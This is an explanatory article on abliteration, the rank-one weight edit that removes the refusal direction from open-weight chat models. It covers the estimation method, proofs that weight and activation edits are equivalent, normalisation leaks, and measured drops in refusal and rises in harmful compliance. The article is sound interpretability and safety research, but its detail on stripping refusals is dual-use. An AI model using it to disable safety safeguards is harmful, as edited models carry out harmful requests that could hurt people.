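# Removing the refusal direction from a language model's weights: what it shows about how weights and activations correspond

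## What is a refusal direction, and how is it found?

A refusal direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations whose removal largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found such directions in a range of open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone may download, and showed that a small change to the weights permanently removes the direction. This change, which practitioners call abliteration, needs no further training, and the edited model answers most of the requests it used to refuse. It is an unusually clean experiment for people who study how neural networks work, because they know exactly what changed and because refusal is a behaviour that developers deliberately strengthen. The result raises the question of how weights encode behaviour in neural networks generally.

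A chat model starts out as a base model, which its developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text more readily than it answers questions, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the purpose of post-training has widened from following instructions to include truthfulness, calibrated confidence and the refusal of harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and often then train it on preferences between answers. Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse. When Du and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the base model opened with a stock refusal phrase 21% of the time and the chat version did so 98% of the time. On harmless prompts, neither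 refused more than 1% of the time.

### The residual stream and the matrices that write to it

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The layers are connected by the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector taken from a table. Each part of each layer then multiplies the current stream by a matrix to get its input, computes something, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds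 the product back to the stream. The paper calls the first of these steps reading and the last two writing.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) puts the work of one layer in a line:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, the two z's are the intermediate results inside attention and the MLP, and the two W's are the output matrices of attention and the MLP. These output matrices and the embedding matrix are the writing matrices. Everything in the stream comes from them, so the stream at any depth is the sum of their outputs. With layers numbered from 0, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 2l + 1 contributions to the input of layer l, one from the embedding and two from each earlier layer, which makes 21 at layer 10.

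What a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer writes its negative, so a signal written early is available to all later layers. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, and it is at least as natural to look for refusal in a direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the coordinates.

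### A concept as a direction

The residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that human-interpretable concepts correspond to directions in that space. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the classic illustration from word vectors, in which "men" minus "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". The words in each pair differ mainly in gender, so the shared difference is a candidate for the gender direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If that were literally true, one could remove a concept from the model's state by subtracting its vector, without changing the other concepts. Researchers have also found directions for abstract properties other than refusal. The survey *Beyond the Black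 Box* (2026) describes a "truth direction" that lets a simple linear classifier separate true statements from false ones across many topics.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that definitions of the linear representation hypothesis vary from paper to paper and do not always agree. It proposes that any such claim should specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the range of inputs. By that standard, the claim that refusal is a direction should also state the model, the layer and token, and the prompts.

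### From two averages to one vector

The usual way to estimate the direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream x at some layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

d = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts), r = d / ‖d‖

Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ gives r, a vector of length one that keeps only the direction. The positions of interest are between the user's request and the answer, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to respond.

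Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, with the harmless prompts scattered around (1, 1) and the harmful ones around (4, 5). The difference in means is then (3, 4), an arrow of length 5 from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Dividing by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Prompts within each cloud differ in topic, wording and length, and much of this variation averages out, but systematic differences between the two sets remain. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in subject and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them, and subtraction alone cannot separate these differences. The difference in means therefore shows only that the direction correlates with refusal.

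It also yields a great many candidates, one for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by intervening on the model, on prompts that had not gone into the averages. They asked three things of a candidate:

- Removing it from the activations must reduce refusal of harmful prompts.
- Adding it must make the model refuse harmless prompts.
- Removing it must barely change how the model responds to harmless prompts.

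The removal test shows whether refusal depends on the direction, and the addition test shows whether adding the direction is enough to cause refusal. The remaining condition is needed because a badly damaged model also stops refusing. If we counted only refusals, a vector whose removal reduced the output to gibberish would look like a success.

A candidate direction can fail these tests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which trains models to withstand the removal of the refusal direction, defines such a direction by the first two conditions. The paper reports that re-estimating the direction continually during fine-tuning was very unstable and unlikely to meet both conditions, so it uses a single vector computed beforehand. The averages remain the standard starting point, and *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* still begins with them.

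This procedure gives an estimated direction, a vector computed from activations and then checked by experiment. It may differ from the causal direction, or directions, that actually produce refusal in the model. A good score on the three tests shows that the estimated and causal directions overlap enough for the intervention to work on the prompts tried.

### Two ways to take the direction out

Directional ablation acts on the activations while the model runs. It subtracts from every activation x its component along r:

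x′ = x − r rᵀx

The product rᵀx is a single number, the amount of r that x contains. In the two-coordinate example, it is 6.4 for the harmful centre (4, 5) and 1.4 for the harmless centre (1, 1). After the subtraction, both centres are at the same point, (0.16, −0.12). This would happen with other numbers too, because the centres differ only along r. A particular harmful prompt at (5, 5) moves to (0.8, −0.6) instead, because the subtraction does not remove differences at right angles to r.

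Ablation also moves the harmless centre, because it sets the component along r to zero, and that component was not zero for harmless prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that, in general, the new activation is not guaranteed to lie anywhere meaningful, and reports that ablation made one model, built on the recurrent RWKV design, produce nonsense. This is one more reason to check the effect on harmless prompts before choosing a vector.

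Weight orthogonalization makes the change once, in the weights. It replaces each writing matrix W by

W′ = W − r rᵀW

so that the matrix can no longer write along r. Nothing has to intervene afterwards while the model runs, and the edited model is an ordinary set of weights that people can copy and share.

This edit is called abliteration. A developer who goes by FailSpy coined the name, a play on "ablation" and "obliterated", and explained it in the model card of an edited Llama 3 model (2024). FailSpy wanted to distinguish such models from the "uncensored" ones people were making by fine-tuning. In the card, FailSpy describes the edit as surgical, with the rest of the model's knowledge and training kept as intact as possible, but warns that the model may still refuse or lecture the user.

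### Three claims in one

Discussions of the edit often conflate three claims: that changing the weights is equivalent to changing the activations, that refusal depends on one direction, and that safety training created that direction. Each claim needs a different kind of support, and one can accept any of them while doubting the others.

The two edits are algebraically equivalent because the stream is a sum of what the writing matrices add to it. The equivalence holds for any direction, including one picked at random, and would hold in a model that had never refused anything, so it cannot by itself be evidence about where refusal resides. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* uses weight orthogonalization defensively, to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off.

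The selection tests only partly support the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. They can show that removing one vector suppresses refusal in a given model, but if refusal needs several directions, removing any one of them could have the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) presents four distinct directions, each of which produces its own style of refusal when researchers steer a model along it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Yeo and colleagues that splits refusal into two axes, one for recognising a harmful request and one for carrying out the refusal. Removing one direction is not always enough to suppress refusal. Du and colleagues also studied Tulu 3, a separate fine-tune of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, and found that removing the model's own best direction lowered refusal only from 99% to 79%.

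The evidence is mixed on whether safety training created the refusal direction. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for the chat models. In two of the three, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction carried over to the base model. Adding it made the base model refuse more, and ablating it almost eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

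These two base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their training data. Both date from after the release of ChatGPT, whose answers had by then spread across the web, and readers of the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next Qwen generation, had mixed instruction data into pre-training. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests, so leaked transcripts cannot fully explain the refusals. But ablation did not stop this base model's refusals, which were short and blunt, while its chat version moralised at length. Fine-tuning seems to have changed this model a good deal more than the other two.

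Du and colleagues tried the reverse transfer, from base model to chat model, and it mostly failed. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B left the refusal rate at 95%, while removing the chat model's own direction lowered it to 1%. The two directions had very low cosine similarity, meaning they were close to perpendicular. Du and colleagues got the same negative result with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the models in which Kissane and colleagues had found that the direction transferred from chat to base.

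The two findings are compatible. If a base model refuses only a fifth of harmful prompts, its difference in means may reflect harmful subject matter far more than refusal. Such a vector would work poorly in the chat model even if the chat model had inherited the underlying mechanism, and the low similarity would then be partly due to a poor estimate. Du and colleagues also found that removing Tulu 3's direction from Meta's own chat model cut refusal from 98% to 36%, which fits this reading. Two developers' separate fine-tunes would be unlikely to produce such interchangeable directions if each had learned its own from scratch, though similar training examples might also explain the result.

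## Why does editing the weights have the same effect as editing the activations?

Directional ablation and weight orthogonalization have the same effect because the residual stream is a sum. Removing the component along the refusal direction r from the running total after every addition, as directional ablation does, gives the same result as removing it from each term before adding it, as weight orthogonalization does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a short appendix.

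### The proof, line by line

Take any writing matrix W, and let t be the vector it multiplies. For an MLP, t is the intermediate result inside the block. For the embedding matrix, t is a list of zeros with a single 1 that picks out the current token. Let x_pre be the stream just before W's output joins it, and x_post the stream just after:

x_post = x_pre + Wt

Directional ablation then subtracts the component along r:

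x′_post = x_post − r rᵀx_post

Putting the first line into the second and multiplying out gives four terms, which fall into two pairs:

x′_post = (x_pre − r rᵀx_pre) + (W − r rᵀW)t

The first bracket is the old stream without its component along r. The second is W′, the matrix from weight orthogonalization, and it multiplies the same input t as before. So far this uses only the distributive law, by which projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting its parts and adding them.

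The last step needs an assumption, namely that ablation has already acted after every earlier addition. In that case x_pre has no component along r, so rᵀx_pre = 0, the subtraction in the first bracket does nothing, and

x′_post = x_pre + W′t

The right-hand side is what a model with the edited matrix computes with no ablation at all.

The assumption that the stream has no component along r holds at every step by induction, though Arditi and colleagues leave most of the argument to the reader. Nothing precedes the embedding, so there is no earlier component along r, and each later step receives a stream without one from the step before. The induction also covers a point that the formulas skip. Attention and the MLP compute the input t from the stream, so a different stream would produce a different t. But if the ablated model and the edited model have had identical streams up to a given step,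 at every token position, they compute the same t, however nonlinear the computation is. Their streams therefore still agree after the addition. This continues through the last layer, where identical streams give identical probabilities for the next token.

The two edits have the same effect only if the ablation is applied everywhere. Arditi and colleagues apply it twice in each layer, after attention and after the MLP, and at all token positions. Ablating r at a single layer, or only at the last token, is a different intervention that the proof does not cover. The proof also leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the stream before each block, but this does not change the result because both models would normalise the same vector.

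### A worked example

If r is again (0.6, 0.8), the matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the input is t = (1, 1), then the output is Wt = (3, 3).

Editing the activation starts with this output, whose component along r is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. Subtracting 4.2r, which is (2.52, 3.36), leaves (0.48, −0.36).

The weight route edits the matrix W before multiplying it by the input. The row vector rᵀW is (3, 1.2), and r times that row is a matrix with rows (1.8, 0.72) and (2.4, 0.96). Subtracting it from W gives W′, with rows (−0.8, 1.28) and (0.6, −0.96). Multiplying W′ by (1, 1) gives (0.48, −0.36), the same result as editing the activations. The two routes agree for every input. Both columns of W′ are perpendicular to r, and every output of W′ is a mixture of those columns, so no output has a component along r.

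Now suppose that the stream already holds (1, 1) when this output arrives. Its component along r is 1.4. If ablation has removed that component, the stream holds (0.16, −0.12) instead, and both routes end at (0.64, −0.48). Otherwise, the edited matrix takes the stream from (1, 1) to (1.48, 0.64), which still has a component of 1.4 along r, because the edited matrix adds nothing along r and cannot remove what is already there.

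### What is rank-one about the edit

A matrix has rank one if it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. Weight orthogonalization subtracts r(rᵀW) from W, and this subtracted matrix has rank one because it is the product of the column r and the row rᵀW. In the example, the column is (0.6, 0.8) and the row is (3, 1.2). A rank-one edit can change every entry of the matrix, as it does here, but this one changes the output only by a multiple of r, whatever the input.

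Arditi and colleagues call their intervention a rank-one weight edit, which describes the change to each matrix separately. Every layer has two writing matrices and the embedding is one more, so a 32-layer model gets 65 rank-one edits. This count assumes that the model has no positional-embedding matrix, which some designs use to add each token's position to the stream. Many newer models don't have one. For example, Google's first Gemma models encode position inside attention, according to the company's report, *Gemma* (2024).

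The 65 edits share the column r, but their rows differ. The row rᵀW lists how strongly each input of W pushes the output along r, and each matrix has its own inputs. Even so, the only free choice in the whole edit is r. In the smaller Gemma model, which has 18 layers and a 2,048-dimensional stream, a vector of 2,048 numbers determines the changes to all 37 writing matrices.

### When the two edits come apart

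Orthogonalizing a matrix always has the same effect as projecting that matrix's output. It matches a projection of the whole stream only if every contribution to the stream goes through the same complete projection and nothing changes the result before it is added to the stream. Many edits used in practice break one of these conditions.

An edit may miss some of what the model adds to the residual stream. Besides the usual matrices that write to the stream, Arditi and colleagues edit the positional-embedding matrix, if there is one, and any output biases. An output bias is a fixed vector b that a block adds to Wt. If b is left unedited, the block still adds the same amount, rᵀb, along r for every prompt.

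Edits commonly leave the embedding matrix unchanged. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares several versions of the edit on older and newer open-weight models, and all of them change only the attention-output and MLP-output matrices. If such an edit is otherwise complete, no layer can write along r, so the amount that each token's embedding contributes along r stays the same through the whole model. That amount depends only on the token at that position, so it can't carry a judgment about the request as a whole. Leaving the embedding matrix unedited may therefore matter little for refusal, although the edit is no longer equivalent to ablation.

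The two methods can have different effects if each layer uses its own direction, which is natural to try because the difference in means yields a separate vector at each layer. Suppose the first layer's matrices are orthogonal to (1, 0) and the layer writes (0, 5). If the second layer uses the direction (0.6, 0.8), then (0, 5) has a component of 4 along it. Ablating the residual stream at the second layer would remove that component, but editing the second layer's matrices would not, because the first layer wrote it.

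Partially removing the component along r from the weights does not have the same effect as partially removing it from the activations. Suppose three blocks each contribute 8 along r, and someone halves the component instead of removing it. Halving each contribution before adding it, as a weight edit does, gives a total of 12. Halving the running total after every addition, as an activation edit does, gives 4, then 6, then 7. Complete removal avoids this discrepancy because removing the component a second time changes nothing, whereas halving it again shrinks it further. The edits in Young's comparison vary in strength from layer to layer, so most are at best approximations to ablation.

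The remaining failure comes from the architecture, and the person making the edit may not notice it. In some models a block's output passes through a normalisation step before it joins the stream. The usual kind is RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

RMSNorm(y) = γ ⊙ y / RMS(y)

Here RMS(y) is the root mean square of y's coordinates, γ is a learned vector with one gain per coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The first Gemma models normalise only the input of each block, which doesn't affect the equivalence. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the output instead. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the model's attention step as h := x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)) and reports that the change made training more stable. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output (*Gemma 2*, 2024).

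In the example, the edited matrix produced (0.48, −0.36), which is perpendicular to r. Dividing by its root mean square, about 0.42, gives (1.13, −0.85), which is still perpendicular because dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its direction. Multiplying each coordinate by its own gain can change the direction. If the gains are 1 and 2, the block adds (1.13, −1.70) to the stream, which has a component of −0.68 along r, so the block still writes along r even though the matrix no longer does. In general, the outputs of the edited matrix all stay perpendicular to r only if the gains are equal on every coordinate where r is nonzero, and nothing in training requires them to be equal.

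Even with equal gains, editing the weights and editing the activations would give different results. With both gains at 1, the unedited output (3, 3) normalises to (1, 1), and ablating r afterwards leaves (0.16, −0.12). The edited model produces (1.13, −0.85), which points the same way but is about seven times as long, because RMSNorm scales the shortened vector back up to standard size. The factor is this large because the example has only two dimensions and most of the output lies along r. In a stream of several thousand dimensions, one direction usually holds a small part of a block's output, so the inflation should be slight.

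*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a study of how refusal works inside several model families, shows how much the normalisation matters in a real model. It splits the attention output of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which also normalises its outputs, into each attention head's contribution. When the calculation ignored the output normalisation, the reconstruction came to 3.05, where 1 would be exact. Including the gain and the division brought it to 0.9999. Llama 3.1, which normalises only inputs, gave 1.0008 with no correction.

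Young measured the leak's effect on refusal by testing one version of the edit, with and without a correction for the gains, on four models that normalise their outputs. The correction lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 4.2 percentage points on Gemma-2-27B, 19.9 on Gemma-4-31B, 3.1 on OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 on Olmo-3.1-32B. All four changes are in the direction expected from the algebra. But Young estimated from repeated runs on two smaller models that a single run's result has a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so the three smaller drops could be noise. The leak also cannot be the main reason the edit sometimes works badly on these models, because Olmo-3.1-32B refused 65.0% of the prompts before the correction and still refused more than half of them after it.

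A smaller problem arises in models that use the same matrix in their first and last steps. Both generations of Gemma reuse the embedding matrix at the end to turn the final stream into a score for each possible token, so editing the embedding also edits this last step. The edit changes the scores only if the vector reaching that step has a component along r. It can have one even after the edits, because these models normalise the final stream first, and the gains of that normalisation can put a component back.

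### An identity for any direction

The proof works for any direction r, so the identity is not evidence about refusal. In the worked example, r = (1, 0) gives (0, 3) whether we edit the weights or the activations.

Because of this identity, results for directional ablation also apply to the equivalent weight edit. Arditi and colleagues measured refusal under directional ablation in 13 chat models, and they note that these measurements also describe the models with edited weights. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, applied the same ablation to four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models complied with more harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms. An exact weight edit along the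 same directions would have the same shortcomings.

However, an edit that matches ablation less exactly may work better. One version Young tested rescales each row of the edited matrix to its original length. Each row produces one coordinate of the output, so this rescaling spoils orthogonality in the same way as unequal gains. Yet it left less refusal than the plainer difference-in-means edit on all ten models. Neither version reproduced ablation exactly, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of exactness, but it does suggest that equivalence to ablation is not what makes an edit effective.

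Arditi and colleagues also used a second intervention, adding the difference in means to the residual stream at one layer. This can be done in the weights too, because adding the same vector at every token position is the same as giving the preceding MLP an extra output bias. Both correspondences are exact because each intervention applies one simple rule to every input, whereas the weight changes that training produces follow no such rule.

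### How far trained weight updates match activation shifts

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when a shift in the activations can do the work of fine-tuning. They began with a single MLP of the kind most current models use. It computes an intermediate vector m from its input h, and then multiplies m by its output matrix W_d:

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h, output = W_d m

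W_g and W_u are the two matrices that read the input, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate. For a given h, write p for φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h and q for φ(W_g h), where φ′ is the derivative of φ. If the input shifts by a small amount Δh, the output changes by approximately

W_d [p ⊙ W_gΔh + q ⊙ W_uΔh]

If instead fine-tuning changes the three matrices by small amounts, the output changes by approximately

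(ΔW_d)m + W_d [p ⊙ (ΔW_g)h + q ⊙ (ΔW_u)h]

Both formulas are first-order, meaning that they leave out terms that shrink with the square of the change.

The brackets have the same form, and changing the matrices that read the input acts like shifting the input by Δh if W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h. But the intermediate vector usually has several times as many coordinates as the stream, so Δh must satisfy far more equations than it has coordinates, and an exact solution will be rare.

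The term (ΔW_d)m is the extra output that a new W_d produces from an unchanged m. It has no counterpart in the first formula, because a shift of the input can only act through the old W_d. For a given input to the MLP, abliteration's entire effect comes from this term. It leaves W_g and W_u unchanged and changes W_d by −r rᵀW_d, so the output changes by −r rᵀW_d m. This is exact for a change of any size, because the output is linear in W_d. The equivalent activation edit is therefore a change to the MLP's output rather than a shift of its input.

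Adila and colleagues therefore moved the intervention to the MLP's output, where adding a vector can account for the missing term. This still misses part of the effect of fine-tuning, which also changes attention, because the stream carries attention's contribution around the MLP. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full stream after the block, depending on the layer. They finally chose to intervene on the stream itself, after the MLP's output has been added, which is also where directional ablation acts.

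At that point, one could in principle always get a perfect match by running the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side and adding the difference between their streams. But the difference is a new vector for every input, and computing it requires the fine-tuned model. Adila and colleagues tested whether a compact rule could replace it. They trained a small adapter at every layer, a low-rank function that computes a shift from the current stream. On six benchmarks and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, its average accuracy came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. When they trained one fixed vector per layer instead, average accuracy fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points. Activation shifts could thus achieve most of what fine-tuning did on these tasks, but they had to depend on the input to get very close.

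Matching accuracy is weaker evidence than matching computation. The adapters learned the tasks directly instead of being translated from an existing weight update, so they could have reached similar scores by other means. Adila and colleagues found some more direct evidence of overlap. When they trained a weight update and an activation adapter together, the two tended to learn the same directions, and the pair gained little over either one alone. Forcing the two to learn perpendicular directions raised the gain to as much as 3.8%, though on some tasks the pair still did no better than the best single method.

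Adila and colleagues also proved that each method can make changes the other cannot. A simplified block computes x + W F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is the block's intermediate result. Changing W affects only the second term, while a linear change to the stream after the addition affects both. Their example uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In one dimension, x + ReLU(x) has slope 1 to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right. Changing the weight on ReLU changes only the slope on the right, while rescaling the sum changes both slopes and keeps the right one at twice the left. Neither method alone can produce slopes of 3 and 4, but the two together can.

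A change to W can reproduce directional ablation, even though ablation is a linear change to the stream after the addition. This works because the incoming x already has no component along r, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The proof in the appendix depends on this same condition, rᵀx_pre = 0. Most linear changes to the stream would alter the incoming x, so by the argument above, a change to W cannot reproduce them.

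Adila and colleagues say that their theoretical link is local and may not hold for large changes. They intervened both at every layer and at a new position within the layer, and their results do not separate the benefits of the two. They tested a moderate range of tasks and models, but not refusal, and reported mainly accuracy, with little on side effects.

### Turning a weight update into a vector

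Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, tried the direct translation. They fine-tuned three models to adopt three styles: answering through elaborate analogies, formatting everything as bullet points, and using grand, archaic language. Each style gave them a low-rank weight update ΔW, which they multiplied by a strength s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. For small s, the stream h at a given layer changes in proportion to s:

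h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

with the derivative taken at s = 0. This derivative is a vector in the residual stream, and adding it should imitate the weight update. It still depends on the prompt x, so they averaged it over many prompts to get one fixed vector.

Both approximations introduce error. The stream may not change in proportion to s all the way to s = 1, and the averaging discards whatever is specific to the prompt. Kunda and colleagues derived an upper bound for each error, and both bounds depend on the stream's second derivatives, which measure how curved its response is. They also designed a way to combine several weight updates while keeping this curvature low.

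To measure the results, they used classifiers to check how often the answers showed the requested style, alone or combined with the others. Vectors added at a single layer achieved 42.6% on average across models and styles, or 46.4% with the low-curvature method. The strongest of the five existing steering methods they tested managed 30.3%. The combined weight updates themselves achieved 78.2% and 79.9%. The gap overstates what the translation loses, since the weight updates acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. In a further experiment they added vectors at all layers, with these results for the low-curvature method:

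| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

Using all the layers closed more than half of the gap for Qwen, closed hardly any of it for Gemma, and widened it for Mistral. One possible reason is that each vector describes how the original model responds to the update, but a vector at a late layer acts on a stream that the earlier vectors have already altered. Curvature seems to be only part of the explanation, since at a single layer the low-curvature method helped Qwen by 9.3 points but Mistral by only 1.8 and Gemma by 0.2.

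The loss also depends heavily on the behaviour. On Gemma, a vector at one layer produced bullet points 60.1% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the weight updates. For analogies, the figures were 0.5% and 61.5%. Adding the same vector for every prompt may be enough to change how a model formats its answers, but a good analogy has to fit the question, and the vector carries no information about the question. If that is right, fixed vectors should imitate training best when the trained behaviour varies little between prompts. Stock refusals vary little, but the decision to refuse depends on the request. Finding out how closely safety training itself resembles a shift along r therefore requires measuring the safety delta, the change that safety training makes to the weights.

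## How completely does removing one direction remove refusal?

Removing the refusal direction from the weights is equivalent to removing it from the activations, so both edits suppress the same amount of refusal, but that amount has to be measured by experiment. In the open chat models of 2024, the edits suppressed most refusals, and the edited models answered the majority of plainly harmful requests. Some refusals survive, and researchers disagree about whether this is because the models have other refusal directions or because the first was poorly estimated.

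### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used 32 more of each to choose one vector. They tested the model with and without ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of misuse. None of these 100 instructions were among those used to compute or choose the vector.

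Each answer received two scores. The refusal score records whether the answer contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The models refused nearly all the instructions before ablation. Ablation reduced refusals steeply, and the classifier marked more answers as unsafe.

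Arditi and colleagues kept both because the two scores can disagree. When prompted for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B produced an explanation that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. The edited Qwen 72B produced one answer that began with a stock refusal but then included the harmful content.

Phrase matching also misses refusals in unusual words. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of steering, compared its own phrase list with an independent judge on 160 answers. The list caught 46 of the 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one other answer. About half of the disagreements came from the two strongest steering settings, where the text had collapsed into repetition, so such a list probably does better on readable answers. But nearly all the errors were missed refusals, which make an edit look more complete than it is.

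To test the converse, Arditi and colleagues added the difference in means to the residual stream while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models normally answered such instructions but now refused them. When asked to list the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B produced a refusal stating that yoga could be dangerous.

The evidence that removing the direction suppresses refusal is more consistent across models than the evidence that adding it causes refusal. When choosing the vectors, Arditi and colleagues measured the log-odds that an answer would begin with a typical refusal token. Ablation lowered the average on harmful prompts to −4.2 or below in every model, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.4% at most. Adding the vector on harmless prompts raised the average to 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.1 for Llama-3 70B, which means a refusal was barely more likely than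 not. Both sets of figures somewhat overstate the effects, because the same prompts were used to select the vectors.

### The system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. A classifier judges whether each answer does what the request asked, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that do. Under HarmBench's rules, each model runs with its default system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer placed before the user's request. Anyone who has the weights can leave this prompt out, so Arditi and colleagues measured the rate with and without it.

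| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited Llama-2 70B carried out 7 of the 159 requests with its system prompt and 100 without it. The weights were the same in both runs, so a success rate is a poor measure of an edit unless the system prompt is reported with it.

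Llama-2's default prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. To test whether this difference explained the results, Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. The success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across twelve different system prompts, the edited 7B models averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

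Some of Llama-2's remaining resistance to harmful requests may therefore come from following an instruction in the prompt, a behavior the edit did not target. The success rate can also be low without refusals, since a model that follows an instruction to be harmless can give a harmless answer to a harmful request.

### What surviving refusal implies

The Llama-2 models normalise only the input of each block, so the edit leaves the residual stream with no component along r at any layer or token. If an edited Llama-2 model still refuses a request, the cause of the refusal must reach the output through directions perpendicular to r.

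This does not yet mean that the model has a second refusal mechanism, because r is only an estimate. Suppose that refusal really runs along a single causal direction c, also of length one, and that r misses it by some angle. Removing the component along r turns c into c − (rᵀc)r. A later layer that reads the stream along c still receives this fraction of the original signal:

cᵀ(c − (rᵀc)r) = 1 − (rᵀc)²

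If the cosine similarity rᵀc is 0.9, 19% of the signal survives, and if it is 0.5, 75% does. The surviving signal might be too weak to trigger a refusal on most prompts but strong enough on the most flagrantly harmful ones. Refusal can therefore persist because the model has a second refusal mechanism or because the direction for its only mechanism was estimated inaccurately, and we can't tell which from the refusal rate.

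### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They infer that it is necessary from ablating it, and that it is sufficient from adding it. More than one direction can pass both tests. For example, if refusal passes through two stages in series, each with its own direction, removing either direction stops refusal. With two parallel routes instead, the direction for each route can be sufficient without being necessary.

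Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that a great many directions pass. They trained vectors directly to have the desired effects, instead of averaging activations, and looked for whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

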